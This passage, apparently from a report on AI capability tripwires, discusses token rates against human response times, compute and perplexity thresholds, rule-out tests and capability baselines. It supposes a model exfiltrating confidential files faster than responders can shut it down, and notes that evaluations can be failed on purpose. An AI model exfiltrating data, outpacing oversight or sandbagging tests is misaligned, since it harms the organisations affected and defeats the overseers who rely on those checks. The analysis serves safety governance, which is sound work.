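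A model's token budget is a better indicator of its ability than its token rate, and the rate limits the budget only when there is a deadline. In half an hour, a model can write 90,000 tokens at 50 per second and 900,000 at 500. The faster service may let the model solve a problem in time, but it doesn't let the model solve anything it couldn't have solved eventually at the slower rate.

### When a system acts faster than people can respond

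Speed matters even when a model's ability stays the same, because people may need to stop a harmful task before it finishes. Suppose a model needs to write 300,000 tokens to copy a company's confidential files to an outside server, and the company's response team needs 30 minutes to understand an alert and shut the model down. At 50 tokens per second, the task takes 100 minutes, leaving the team 70 minutes to spare. At 500 tokens per second, it takes 10 minutes, so the model finishes copying the files 20 minutes before the team can shut it down.

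The highest token rate at which the team can still act in time follows from the earlier formula for completion time, $T = n/r + w$ (writing time plus waiting time). Let $d$ be the delay before anyone receives an alert and $R$ the time people then need to respond. They are in time if $d + R \leq n/r + w$, which means that the token rate must be no higher than

$$r^{*} = \frac{n}{d + R - w}$$

In the example, with an immediate alert and no waiting, $r^{*}$ is 300,000 tokens divided by 1,800 seconds, or about 167 tokens per second. If the alert comes ten minutes late, $r^{*}$ falls to 125. If the alert is ten minutes late and the model must also spend 20 minutes waiting for files to transfer, $r^{*}$ rises to 250. If the waiting takes at least as long as the alert and response together, the team will be in time however fast the model writes.

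A speed threshold should therefore come from the response time, and not from how far a model's speed exceeds that of the last model. A tenfold increase from 5 tokens per second to 50 would do no harm here, while an increase from 150 to 200 would remove the team's chance of stopping the task. The same task needs very different thresholds depending on who responds:

| Response to an immediate alert (invented figures) | Time needed | Highest safe token rate |
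|---|---|---|
| Staff called in at night | 4 hours | 21 per second |
| Staff on duty | 30 minutes | 167 per second |
| Staff on duty, with AI to analyse the logs | 10 minutes | 500 per second |
| Automatic shutdown | 1 minute | 5,000 per second |

At GPT-5.6 Sol's standard rate of about 54 tokens per second, the staff on duty would be able to respond in time, but those called in at night would not. At its Ultrafast rate of 750 tokens per second, only the automatic shutdown would be fast enough.

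The third row has some basis in practice. OpenAI uses Ultrafast in its own incident response to read logs and suggest what to check next, while engineers remain responsible for judgement and for making any fix. Faster models can shorten the time spent reading, but if people need ten minutes to decide, the response takes at least ten minutes, however fast the analysis is.

A threshold on the token rate alone can miss models that finish the task too fast for the staff on duty. Newer models often need fewer tokens, and one that needed only 60,000 would be too fast at just 33 tokens per second. Ten copies of a model might also divide the task and finish it in ten minutes at 50 tokens per second each. It is safer to set the threshold on the time taken to complete the whole task, and to measure that time again with each new model. A developer can also leave a safety buffer, for example by requiring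 that the task take at least twice as long as the staff's response.

It also isn't sensible to investigate every model that passes such a threshold, because fast models mostly do harmless work. A more proportionate response is to make the system wait for approval before any irreversible step, or to install an automatic shutdown. The threshold also matters only for models that can carry out the harmful task. AISI's simulated networks can test whether a model has that ability, but not whether it would act faster than a response team, because they had no active defenders. AISI plans to add real-time incident response to its tests.

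### When a change in speed deserves an inquiry

A change in speed might also signal that something else has gone wrong, but ordinary causes are so common that they need ruling out first.

The simplest explanation for a change in speed is that the service has switched modes. Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for its programming tool Claude Code explains that the tool drops to standard speed when a user reaches the fast-mode rate limit, and returns to fast mode later. It may also run at standard speed if a company's network blocks the request that checks whether fast mode is available. Either can change the token rate by a factor of 2.5 without anyone choosing it. Anthropic's API records the speed used for each request, so this is quick to check.

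Speed can also change because of settings that control how much the model reasons. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long delays had made the program appear frozen. On March 26, to reduce delays further, it began clearing the model's old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug caused the clearing to happen at every turn, which made the model seem forgetful and repetitive (Willison, 2026). Users complained about quality for six weeks before Anthropic published its explanation. The symptoms varied because three separate changes had affected different users at different times, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). None of the three altered the model's weights, and the two described here were meant to make the product faster but made it worse.

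The workload can also affect speed. *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding* (2025) found that speculative decoding speeds up some kinds of input consistently more than others, so a service may slow down because its customers start asking about different things. Engineers can test for this by running a fixed set of prompts, with fixed settings, on otherwise idle hardware. If the speed on those prompts hasn't changed, the cause is probably the workload or the number of users. If it has changed, they should look for new chips, a different draft model or a change in numerical precision.

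A change in speed is worth investigating if it persists on the fixed prompts and no recorded change in hardware, software or workload explains it. Even then, the most likely explanation is that someone forgot to record a change. More worryingly, someone may have replaced the model or altered its settings without permission or, if the model has slowed down, may be using the chips for another purpose. These would be failures of security and control, and would show little about whether the model had gained new abilities. Only the company running the model can do most of these checks, because outside customers don't see its records.

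### Speed superintelligence

In *Superintelligence*, which also discusses tripwires, Bostrom describes a *speed superintelligence*, a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, contrasts it with a *collective superintelligence*, made of many smaller minds working together, and a *quality superintelligence*, which can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice at any speed. The outside world would seem very slow to a speed superintelligence. At a thousand times human speed, it would do a year of human thinking in under nine hours.

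The response-time rule covers whether people can stop a known task, but a sufficiently fast mind could also take on projects that nobody has thought to guard against, because they would take a person decades. Bostrom also argued that any of the three kinds could eventually produce the others. A fast mind could use its extra time to design a better one, so a large enough difference in speed might lead to a difference in ability.

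That depends on the system being able to do the work at ordinary speed. A model that stops making progress after a few million tokens, as older models did on AISI's simulated attack, will get stuck sooner on a faster chip. In an essay on Edge, Bostrom called speed the most obvious advantage, since an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one, but he suggested that better designs and learning methods might matter even more.

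The writer Kevin Kelly has objected that faster thinking would soon be limited by slower processes, according to *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group. In the completion-time formula, $n/r$ shrinks towards zero as the token rate rises, but the waiting time $w$ remains. If 12% of the time on Cerebras's professional tasks really was waiting, then no chip could complete them more than about nine times as fast as the standard service. A project that depends on growing cells or building factories would gain far less. Kelly's objection is weakest for work that people do entirely on computers, such as writing software or breaking into networks, because it involves much less waiting.

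## Which measures of capability to watch

Speed alone shows little about what a model can do, so most tripwires rely on measures of ability. Because developers can't measure a catastrophe that hasn't happened, they have to start from a threat model and derive something they can score. That score is only as good as the reasoning that connects it to the threat model.

### From a threat model to a score

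Consider the threat model behind Anthropic's tripwire on the pace of progress, in which AI systems take over AI research and dangerous capabilities arrive faster than safeguards. It takes three steps to get from there to a number:

1. Work out what ability the threat requires. AI systems can't take over AI research unless they can do the work of skilled research engineers with little supervision.
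2. Find a task that requires that ability. Research engineers need to be able to make programs run faster, so a tester might ask the model to speed up a program that trains a small language model.
3. Choose a score and a mark to compare it with. The score could be how many times faster the program runs afterwards, and the mark could be four times, if a competent engineer should manage that.

Every step assumes that one thing requires another, so failing the test is much more reassuring than passing it is alarming. If the model can't speed up the program fourfold, it probably can't do a research engineer's work, and the threat is probably some way off. If it can, it may still be unable to choose a good research question, notice that a result is a fluke, or keep a project on course for months.

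The reassurance also depends on every step being right. If each has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all three are right is

$$0.95^3 \approx 0.86$$

which leaves a one in seven chance of a mistake somewhere. In this example, the first step is the most doubtful. If the acceleration at Anthropic came largely from people using models as research assistants, as METR found, then AI can greatly speed up research before it can replace the engineers, and a test for replacement would come too late.

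### Which abilities deserve a tripwire

Tests cost money and safeguards cost more, so developers need a way to decide which abilities justify them. Karnofsky proposed five criteria in his 2024 sketch of possible tripwires. First, the ability should be part of a plausible threat model, meaning that a widely released model with that ability and no special safeguards would add to the risks society already faces. Second, the safeguards should be difficult to put in place, because a developer can adopt easy ones without waiting for an alarm. Third, the potential damage without them should be very high, with a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. Fourth, the description of the ability should be specific enough to guide the design of a very demanding test. Fifth, the ability should be one that might emerge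 fairly soon.

The damage criterion covers only the damage that would remain after people had responded. A model that was very good at fraud might not qualify, because early cases could lead banks to invest in better detection, perhaps using the same kind of AI, before the losses became too large.

Karnofsky lists six abilities. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: guiding a non-expert through making and releasing one, and helping a state with moderate resources deploy far more damaging ones. Two more concern cyberattacks. One is making professional persuasion much more cost-effective, and the last is automating or dramatically accelerating AI research.

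Automated AI research meets most of the criteria easily. One safeguard is to protect a model's weights from theft by determined attackers, which could take a lot of advance planning. The damage is harder to judge because it would come indirectly, through whatever the faster research produced, so any estimate depends on estimates for all the other threats.

Karnofsky calls the very demanding test a *limit eval*, the hardest evaluation of an ability that someone could, in principle, run within a year or so. For biological weapons, a model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. For automated research, testers might give a model some chips and an open research question, then check whether it can produce in a month what a good team would produce in a year. A model that succeeded might still lack the dangerous ability in the real world,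 but testers would have no harder test to try. Karnofsky therefore thinks developers should assume a strong possibility that such a model has the ability, and act accordingly.

Limit evals also help people design cheaper tests. Testers can check for any skill the limit eval requires, and if the model lacks it, they don't need to run the full eval. For example, a model that can't make a small training program run faster won't complete a year's research in a month.

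### Precursory capabilities

A tripwire on a dangerous ability itself may leave no time to prepare. *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, proposes setting tripwires on the abilities that must come first. It defines these as skills a model must have before it can take a certain action, and groups them into zones, from basic skills to those closest to the dangerous ability.

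For automated research, the zones might be, in order, writing code that runs, carrying out an experiment someone else designed, working out why an experiment failed, and deciding which experiments are worth running. A company could require stronger safeguards in each successive zone. Apollo Research also wants developers to tell government bodies such as AISI about each precursor as soon as they find it, before they release the model. Those bodies would warn one another and handle the information more carefully the closer the precursor was to the dangerous capability.

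This would give more warning than a single threshold, and outsiders could check it more easily than a vague phrase like "meaningfully improved assistance", which Karnofsky quotes from an early version of OpenAI's policy. But it is hard to establish that a skill is necessary, because an AI system may reach the same result by another route. Suppose a good researcher runs 50 experiments a year and 10% of them produce something useful, giving five useful results. An AI system with poor judgement might succeed only 0.1% of the time, but if it can run 10,000 experiments a year, it will get ten. A developer who was waiting for the system to develop good judgement would miss the acceleration. A new model might also gain several precursors at once, and four zones would then give little more warning than one.

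### Rule-out tests and how they wear out

A test whose failure shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but whose passing does not show that it has it, is a *rule-out test*. Anthropic had a suite of these for AI research. The tasks resembled the one in the example above, and for some time the suite helped the company to argue that its models were well short of automating its research. Claude Mythos Preview then went beyond the marks, as two of the tasks show:

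| Task | Anthropic's mark | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a kernel, a small program that does one heavily used calculation on a processor | 300 times (the top mark) | 399 times |
| Speed up the training of a model | 4 times | 52 times |

Anthropic concluded that the suite no longer showed the model to be below the threshold for automated research, though this does not mean the model was above it. The company had to look for other evidence, including how fast its models were improving.

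These scores depend partly on how slow the program was to begin with, so a speed-up of 52 times, though 13 times the mark, doesn't show that the model is 13 times as close to automating research. If a wasteful program takes 520 minutes and the best possible version takes ten, nobody can speed it up more than 52 times. The same model might gain only a few per cent on code that Anthropic's engineers had already spent months improving.

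Bayes' rule shows how such a suite loses its value. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 100 could automate AI research, but two of those fail the test because of poor elicitation. Among the other 900, 10% pass in an early generation, but 95% pass in a later one because general programming ability has improved.

| Generation (invented figures) | Chance that a model which fails has the ability | Chance that a model which passes has the ability |
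|---|---|---|
| Early | 2/812, or 0.2% | 98/188, or 52% |
| Later | 2/47, or 4.3% | 98/953, or 10.3% |

In the early generation, failing the test lowers the probability from 10% to almost nothing. In the later one, passing barely changes the probability because nearly every model passes, so the same test no longer separates models that have the ability from models that don't.

Karnofsky warned in 2024 that as models improved, easy evaluations would no longer provide reassurance but wouldn't clearly show danger either. Testers can use harder tasks instead, but a task that takes a skilled person months is expensive to build, and comparing a model's work on it with a person's is slow. This is one reason for the interest in cheaper measures that don't depend on particular tasks.

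### Training compute

The cheapest measure is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A common estimate is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about $6 \times 10^{11} \times 1.5 \times 10^{13} = 9 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

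That would put it just under the best-known legal threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The model's developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model, but can try to rebut the presumption.

In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 set a threshold ten times higher, requiring companies to report to the federal government on models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same number to define the frontier models whose developers must publish transparency reports and notify the state of critical safety incidents.

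Compute suits legislation because developers can count it before they start training, when there isn't yet a model to test. Outsiders can also check the figure roughly from the hardware. If 20,000 chips can each perform $10^{15}$ operations per second and spend 40% of that capacity on useful work, they will perform about $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations in 60 days. A developer who claimed to have used a tenth of that would have to account for the difference.

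The main weakness of compute as a measure is that it tracks what goes into a model rather than the resulting capability. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a result that takes $10^{26}$ operations today will take about $4 \times 10^{24}$ in three years, which is below both legal thresholds. Automated research could produce this kind of improvement, so in the running example a compute threshold might not be triggered as the danger grew. Such a threshold also leaves out the extra reasoning a model does when people use it, which MIRI found can partly make up for less training.

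*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) raised a related concern about rules based on the scale of *pretraining*, the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Such rules apply to a few large companies, which can best bear the burden, and leave ordinary users alone. But the paper described increasing evidence that companies were running short of good training data and struggling to improve their models by scaling up pretraining. If progress came from other sources, the rules would apply to the wrong models.

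These objections are serious if regulators use compute to identify dangerous models, but much less so if they use it only to decide whose models need closer testing. Anthropic's proposal for binding rules uses compute for the second purpose. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover developers who train models with more than $10^{25}$ operations and who either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Those developers would face outside audits.

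### Perplexity

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI companies should measure what training achieves by comparing their models' perplexity, or how well the models predict text, and should use this measure to inform shared safety standards.

For each position in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity depends only on the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$ that it gave to the tokens that actually did:

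$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Perplexity equals one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in a text. If a text had two tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16, the geometric mean would be $\sqrt{1/64} = 1/8$ and the perplexity would be 8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

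Predicting text well requires more than a feel for language. For example, a model has to be able to do a sum to predict the number at the end of it. Pachocki regards pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence and most other methods as ways of harnessing it. Perplexity also doesn't require a collection of tasks, unlike a capability index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score.

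OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the levels at which the company saw new abilities appear in its models. The middle column below shows the equivalent average probabilities (geometric means), assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What OpenAI's models could do |
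|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 40% | Reason productively in writing before answering (GPT-4) |
| Below 0.80 | 45% or more | Transformative work in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects more such abilities |

A model began to answer long-standing mathematical questions one after another at a log-perplexity of about 0.76, which corresponds to an average probability of 47% per token. This is only 0.23 lower than GPT-3.5's log-perplexity, but the difference applies to every token, so the later model gives a typical passage of 100 tokens $e^{23}$, or about ten billion, times as much probability.

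#### OpenAI's proposed limits

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. He expects that AI could help produce many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and doubts that monitoring would improve as quickly.

Perplexity has an advantage over compute for this threat. If an AI system discovered a training method that was ten times as efficient, a company could adopt it without using more compute, and the improvement would show up only in the perplexity of its next model. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki's claim that the measure would work "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process".

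OpenAI made this company policy in a November 30 post. According to Anews, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote the post. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". The company wants to limit how far AI can surpass people, and the limits could change as safeguards improve and people become more capable. To go beyond the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show *monitorability*, meaning that people can reliably tell what a model is doing. OpenAI chose this condition because its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

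The proposal still lacks most of what a tripwire needs. Neither post gives a number for the first threshold. Pachocki suggests that one milestone might be a successor to *chain-of-thought monitors*, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. But IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that Reuters found he didn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. The companies would have to agree on a second measure, for monitorability, which may be harder to define than the first.

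#### Weaknesses of perplexity

Mint lists four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. One is that companies can't easily compare their scores because they use different test texts and training data. Microsoft's AI chief makes the same point in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. O’Shei (2026) adds in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that scores depend on how a model divides text into tokens.

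Two models that predict a passage equally well can have different log-perplexities if they divide it into different numbers of tokens. Suppose both give the passage the same probability, and that its negative logarithm is 900. If one model divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.90, about the same as GPT-4's. If the other divides it into 1,200 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.75, which is beyond the level at which OpenAI's model began to solve open mathematical problems. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the companies would still have to agree on a test text.

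Choosing a text to test how well models predict isn't simple. If the companies all know the text, it may end up in their training data, and a model that has memorised a text predicts it very well. If each company keeps its own text secret, nobody can compare the results. A trusted outsider could test every model on newly written text, but would need access to the models, including those still in training.

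Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, points out that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Pachocki agrees that it wasn't obvious in advance, and says that OpenAI may not be testing for the abilities that come next. A company can therefore commit to stopping at 0.70, but it can't say what danger that would avoid. A good score also doesn't mean that a model's answers are true, a point that PYMNTS attributes to Google DeepMind researchers. A model predicts people's writing better if it has learned the mistakes they commonly make.

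The third weakness, and the most damaging for a tripwire, is that perplexity covers only pretraining. A model's score doesn't improve when it reasons at length before answering, even though such reasoning drastically increases what it can do. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The company made its models much better at reasoning in that time, and a tripwire on perplexity would have missed nearly all of that improvement. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* was right about those years, but pretraining has since recovered. OpenAI's scores improved steeply in 2026, which the company attributes mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation.

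Finally, nobody knows how low perplexity can go, because some of what people write is unpredictable even in principle. If the floor for log-perplexity were 0.60, a drop from 0.99 to 0.94 would remove about an eighth of the error that training could remove, while an equal drop from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half. Pachocki expects smaller gains to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. Thresholds should therefore get closer together as perplexity falls, but nobody can calculate by how much without knowing the floor.

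#### How others responded

Most of the people Mowshowitz quotes still welcomed the proposal. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits on. A colleague who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally, was unsure perplexity was exactly the right metric but thought it much better than compute alone, because greater efficiency appears to be a large part of the recent acceleration. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might result from how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges it tested the models on a small amount of text.

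Mowshowitz suggests that companies begin by publishing scores that are comparable only among their own models. Such scores would be enough for a tripwire on the rate of progress, which compares a company's new models with its earlier ones, but not for a single limit across companies, since 0.70 would then have to mean the same thing at OpenAI as at Google.

#### Amodei's proposals

On November 30, Dario Amodei also called for capability thresholds, but he doesn't appear to have named a measure. The call is the last of five principles for legislation in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Neither the summary of all five in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) nor the report carried by WPXI includes a measure of capability. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic hasn't named a specific alternative to perplexity, though it has said it prefers evaluations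 of capability.

Amodei's proposed waiting period also needs a measure of capability. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. In Mynavi News' summary, the legal waiting period would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities, so someone would have to decide what counts as significant. Regulators could avoid most disputes by applying the wait to every new frontier model. The measure that triggers the wait can be cruder than one that triggers a ban, because a mistaken two-month delay does far less harm than a mistaken ban.

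### Comparing the measures

A developer advertising a model wants a high score, but one who must stop at a threshold has a reason to keep the score below it, for example by giving the model fewer tools in a test or dividing text into larger tokens. Whoever sets the tripwire therefore has to guard against scores that are too low as well as too high.

The measures that are easy to take are most useful for deciding when to run the more demanding ones. For automated research, compute could determine which developers have to take part. An unusual fall in perplexity during pretraining could then prompt testing before the developer has finished the model. Only models that passed the rule-out tests would need a limit eval. Regular testing would have to continue even when perplexity was flat, because perplexity misses gains from reasoning. The ratings below are rough judgements.

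| Measure | Cost | Link to harm | Ease of manipulation | Comparability between companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very low, and available before training | Weak, because it ignores efficiency and later reasoning | Hard to hide, but more efficient methods can avoid the threshold | High |
| Perplexity | Low | Weak, because nobody knows which abilities appear at which score | Fairly easy, through the choice of tokens, test text and training data | Low unless an outsider tests every model on the same text |
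| Rule-out suite | Moderate | Good while models fail, slight once most of them pass | Fairly easy to fail on purpose, and practice on similar tasks helps models pass | Moderate if companies share the tasks |
| Limit eval | Very high | The closest available | Hard to pass without the ability, but easy to fail on purpose | Low, because few companies will run the same one |

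## How a baseline is set and a departure from it detected

A score of 70% on a biology test means little without something to compare it with. Evaluators use four baselines: the previous model, human experts, the trend in earlier models, and the progress that would have happened without AI's help. These can lead to very different conclusions about the same score, as an invented example shows:

| Baseline | Expected score | Question it answers | Answer for a model that scores 70% |
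|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 55% | How much did this release add? | 15 points, a large jump |
| Human experts | 40% | Does the model know more than specialists do? | Yes, on this test |
| Extrapolated trend | 68% | Is progress faster than it used to be? | Hardly |
| Progress without AI help | 60% | How much has AI contributed to the progress? | 10 points |

Whether this model counts as a leap or as business as usual depends on the baseline, and which baseline to use depends on the threat model. If the danger is that a novice could get expert help with a biological weapon, the comparison with experts matters most, and it makes no difference whether the model fits the trend. If the danger is that AI research will advance faster than its safeguards, the trend and the estimate without AI help matter more.

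### Strengths and weaknesses of the four baselines

Comparing a model with the previous one is easy, because the developer can run the same test on both. AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, showed a stark difference in December 2026. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But an all-or-nothing test doesn't show how large the improvement was, because GPT-5.6 Sol might have been one step short of success or far from it.

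If the baseline is the previous model's score, it rises with each improved release, and steady growth can go undetected. Suppose a developer investigates any model that beats its predecessor by 20 points or more. Five releases that each add 10 points would raise the score from 30% to 80% without triggering an investigation.

Human experts are a steadier baseline because their abilities change little from year to year, but choosing the experts is difficult. AISI gave its chemistry and biology questions to people with doctorates or equivalent professional experience, who scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Four years of work in biosecurity policy could count as equivalent experience, even if the person knew little about laboratory technique. A model can therefore outscore these experts and still do worse than a specialist in the relevant field.

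Extrapolating a trend requires an assumption about its shape. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compared several curves for time horizons from 2019 to early 2025 and found that exponential growth fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date). Someone who had expected a straight line would have seen an acceleration every year, even though the doubling time hadn't changed.

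Progress without AI help is the hardest baseline to set, because no leading company is building models without AI for comparison. It is also the only one that gives the *AI-attributable acceleration*, the part of a speed-up that comes from AI systems doing research and engineering. METR's rough estimate is that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If progress there was 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, then the rate without AI would have been

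$$1.9 - (0.8 \times 0.9) = 1.18$$

times the earlier rate. METR considers the 80% very uncertain. It also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make whatever followed look fast.

### Building a capability index

Establishing a trend requires a long series of comparable scores. A single benchmark can't provide one because models soon get nearly everything right, so a capability index combines many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI maintains. Anthropic uses its own version of that index to measure its models' progress.

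The method gives each model a capability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 2, a hard one has a difficulty of 3, and both have a slope of 2. Model A takes only the easy test and scores 73%. Solving the formula for $C$ gives

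$$C = D + \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} = 2 + \frac{0.99}{2} \approx 2.5$$

Model B takes only the hard test and scores 50%, so its capability is 3. That is half a unit higher than the other model's capability, although the two models never took the same test.

The two tests can be compared because other models took both. A model with a capability of 2.25, for example, should score 62% on the easy test and 18% on the hard one, and gaps like this show how much harder the second test is. Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes beforehand, so Ho and colleagues estimated them all together from 1,324 scores, which covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They looked for the values whose predicted scores came closest to the real ones.

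The scale is arbitrary, because the predictions stay the same if you add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI's published index uses a different scale, so its points aren't the same size as these units. A tripwire on a doubled rate doesn't depend on the choice of scale, because stretching the scale multiplies the old and new rates by the same factor.

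#### From index units to hours

From 2023 to late 2025, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. To give these units some meaning, Ho and colleagues matched them to METR's time horizons and found a close relationship:

$$h \approx e^{3.69C - 4.58}$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon in minutes. For GPT-5 this gives 181 minutes, which lies between METR's two estimates of 138 and 214. An increase of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by $e^{3.69 \times 0.55} \approx 7.6$, so steady progress on the index corresponds to a time horizon that doubles about every four months. A chart in hours would curve steeply upwards while the index rose in a straight line. People therefore need to agree on the scale before they can agree on whether progress is accelerating.

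#### What a single number leaves out

One number can't capture every difference between models. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The choice of benchmarks also affects the estimated trend. Ho and colleagues recalculated it 100 times, dropping some benchmarks at random each time, and 95% of the estimated rates fell between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year.

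They also checked whether developers had trained their models to do well on popular tests. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers publicly report than on those they don't. The difference equals less than three months of progress and wasn't statistically significant.

A more basic problem is that scores flatten near 100%. On the easy benchmark in the example, a model with a capability of 4 should score 98.2%, and one with a capability of 5, 99.8%. Almost two years of progress would add less than two points, and a few faulty questions could cancel that gain. Without a steady supply of harder benchmarks, the index would understate progress or miss an acceleration.

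### How trend baselines shift

The index also shows how much a trend depends on the period it covers. Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, when the rate rose 1.95-fold, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This was just short of the doubling they had chosen as their criterion for an acceleration. With sparser data going back to 2019, the increase was only about 1.7-fold.

Suppose a company had agreed to act if the rate doubled. If its baseline was the rate before April 2024, the threshold would be about 0.70 units a year, and the rate since then would almost have reached it. If the baseline was the average rate over the whole period, the threshold would be 1.10. If it was the rate since April 2024, the threshold would be 1.38, and the rate would have to double again before the company acted.

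#### Cyberattack skills

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models on its hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months, based on the trend since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks 80% of the time. A year later, this horizon would be 45 minutes if it doubled every 8 months, as in the November baseline, or 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months, as in the February one. A model with a one-hour horizon at that point would look like an acceleration against the November baseline but a slowdown against the February one.

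In May 2026, AISI said it was unclear whether the two exceptional models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. AISI was less cautious in its December statement, where it called progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that progress would slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The article gives no new doubling time.

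Updating a baseline like this is risky, because if AISI added each exceptional model to the trend and judged the next one against the new line, a continuing acceleration would soon look normal. It is safer to keep the old baseline for the tripwire and use the updated trend for forecasts.

#### Software tasks

METR's estimates for software tasks show the effect of changing the starting date. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) compares the doubling time on an old and a new collection of tasks. The last column gives the new figures as growth per year.

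| Start of the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17 times |

Tenfold growth in the best time horizon over the next year would be far above the trend since 2019 but well below the trend since 2024. A study of hacking tasks by the research firm Lyptus Research also found faster growth since 2024, with a doubling time of 5.7 months compared with 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

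A baseline with a recent starting date reflects current conditions better, but there are fewer models to fit it to. If the date is left open, people can look at the chart and then choose a date that makes the newest model look alarming or ordinary. A company should therefore write the starting date into the tripwire.

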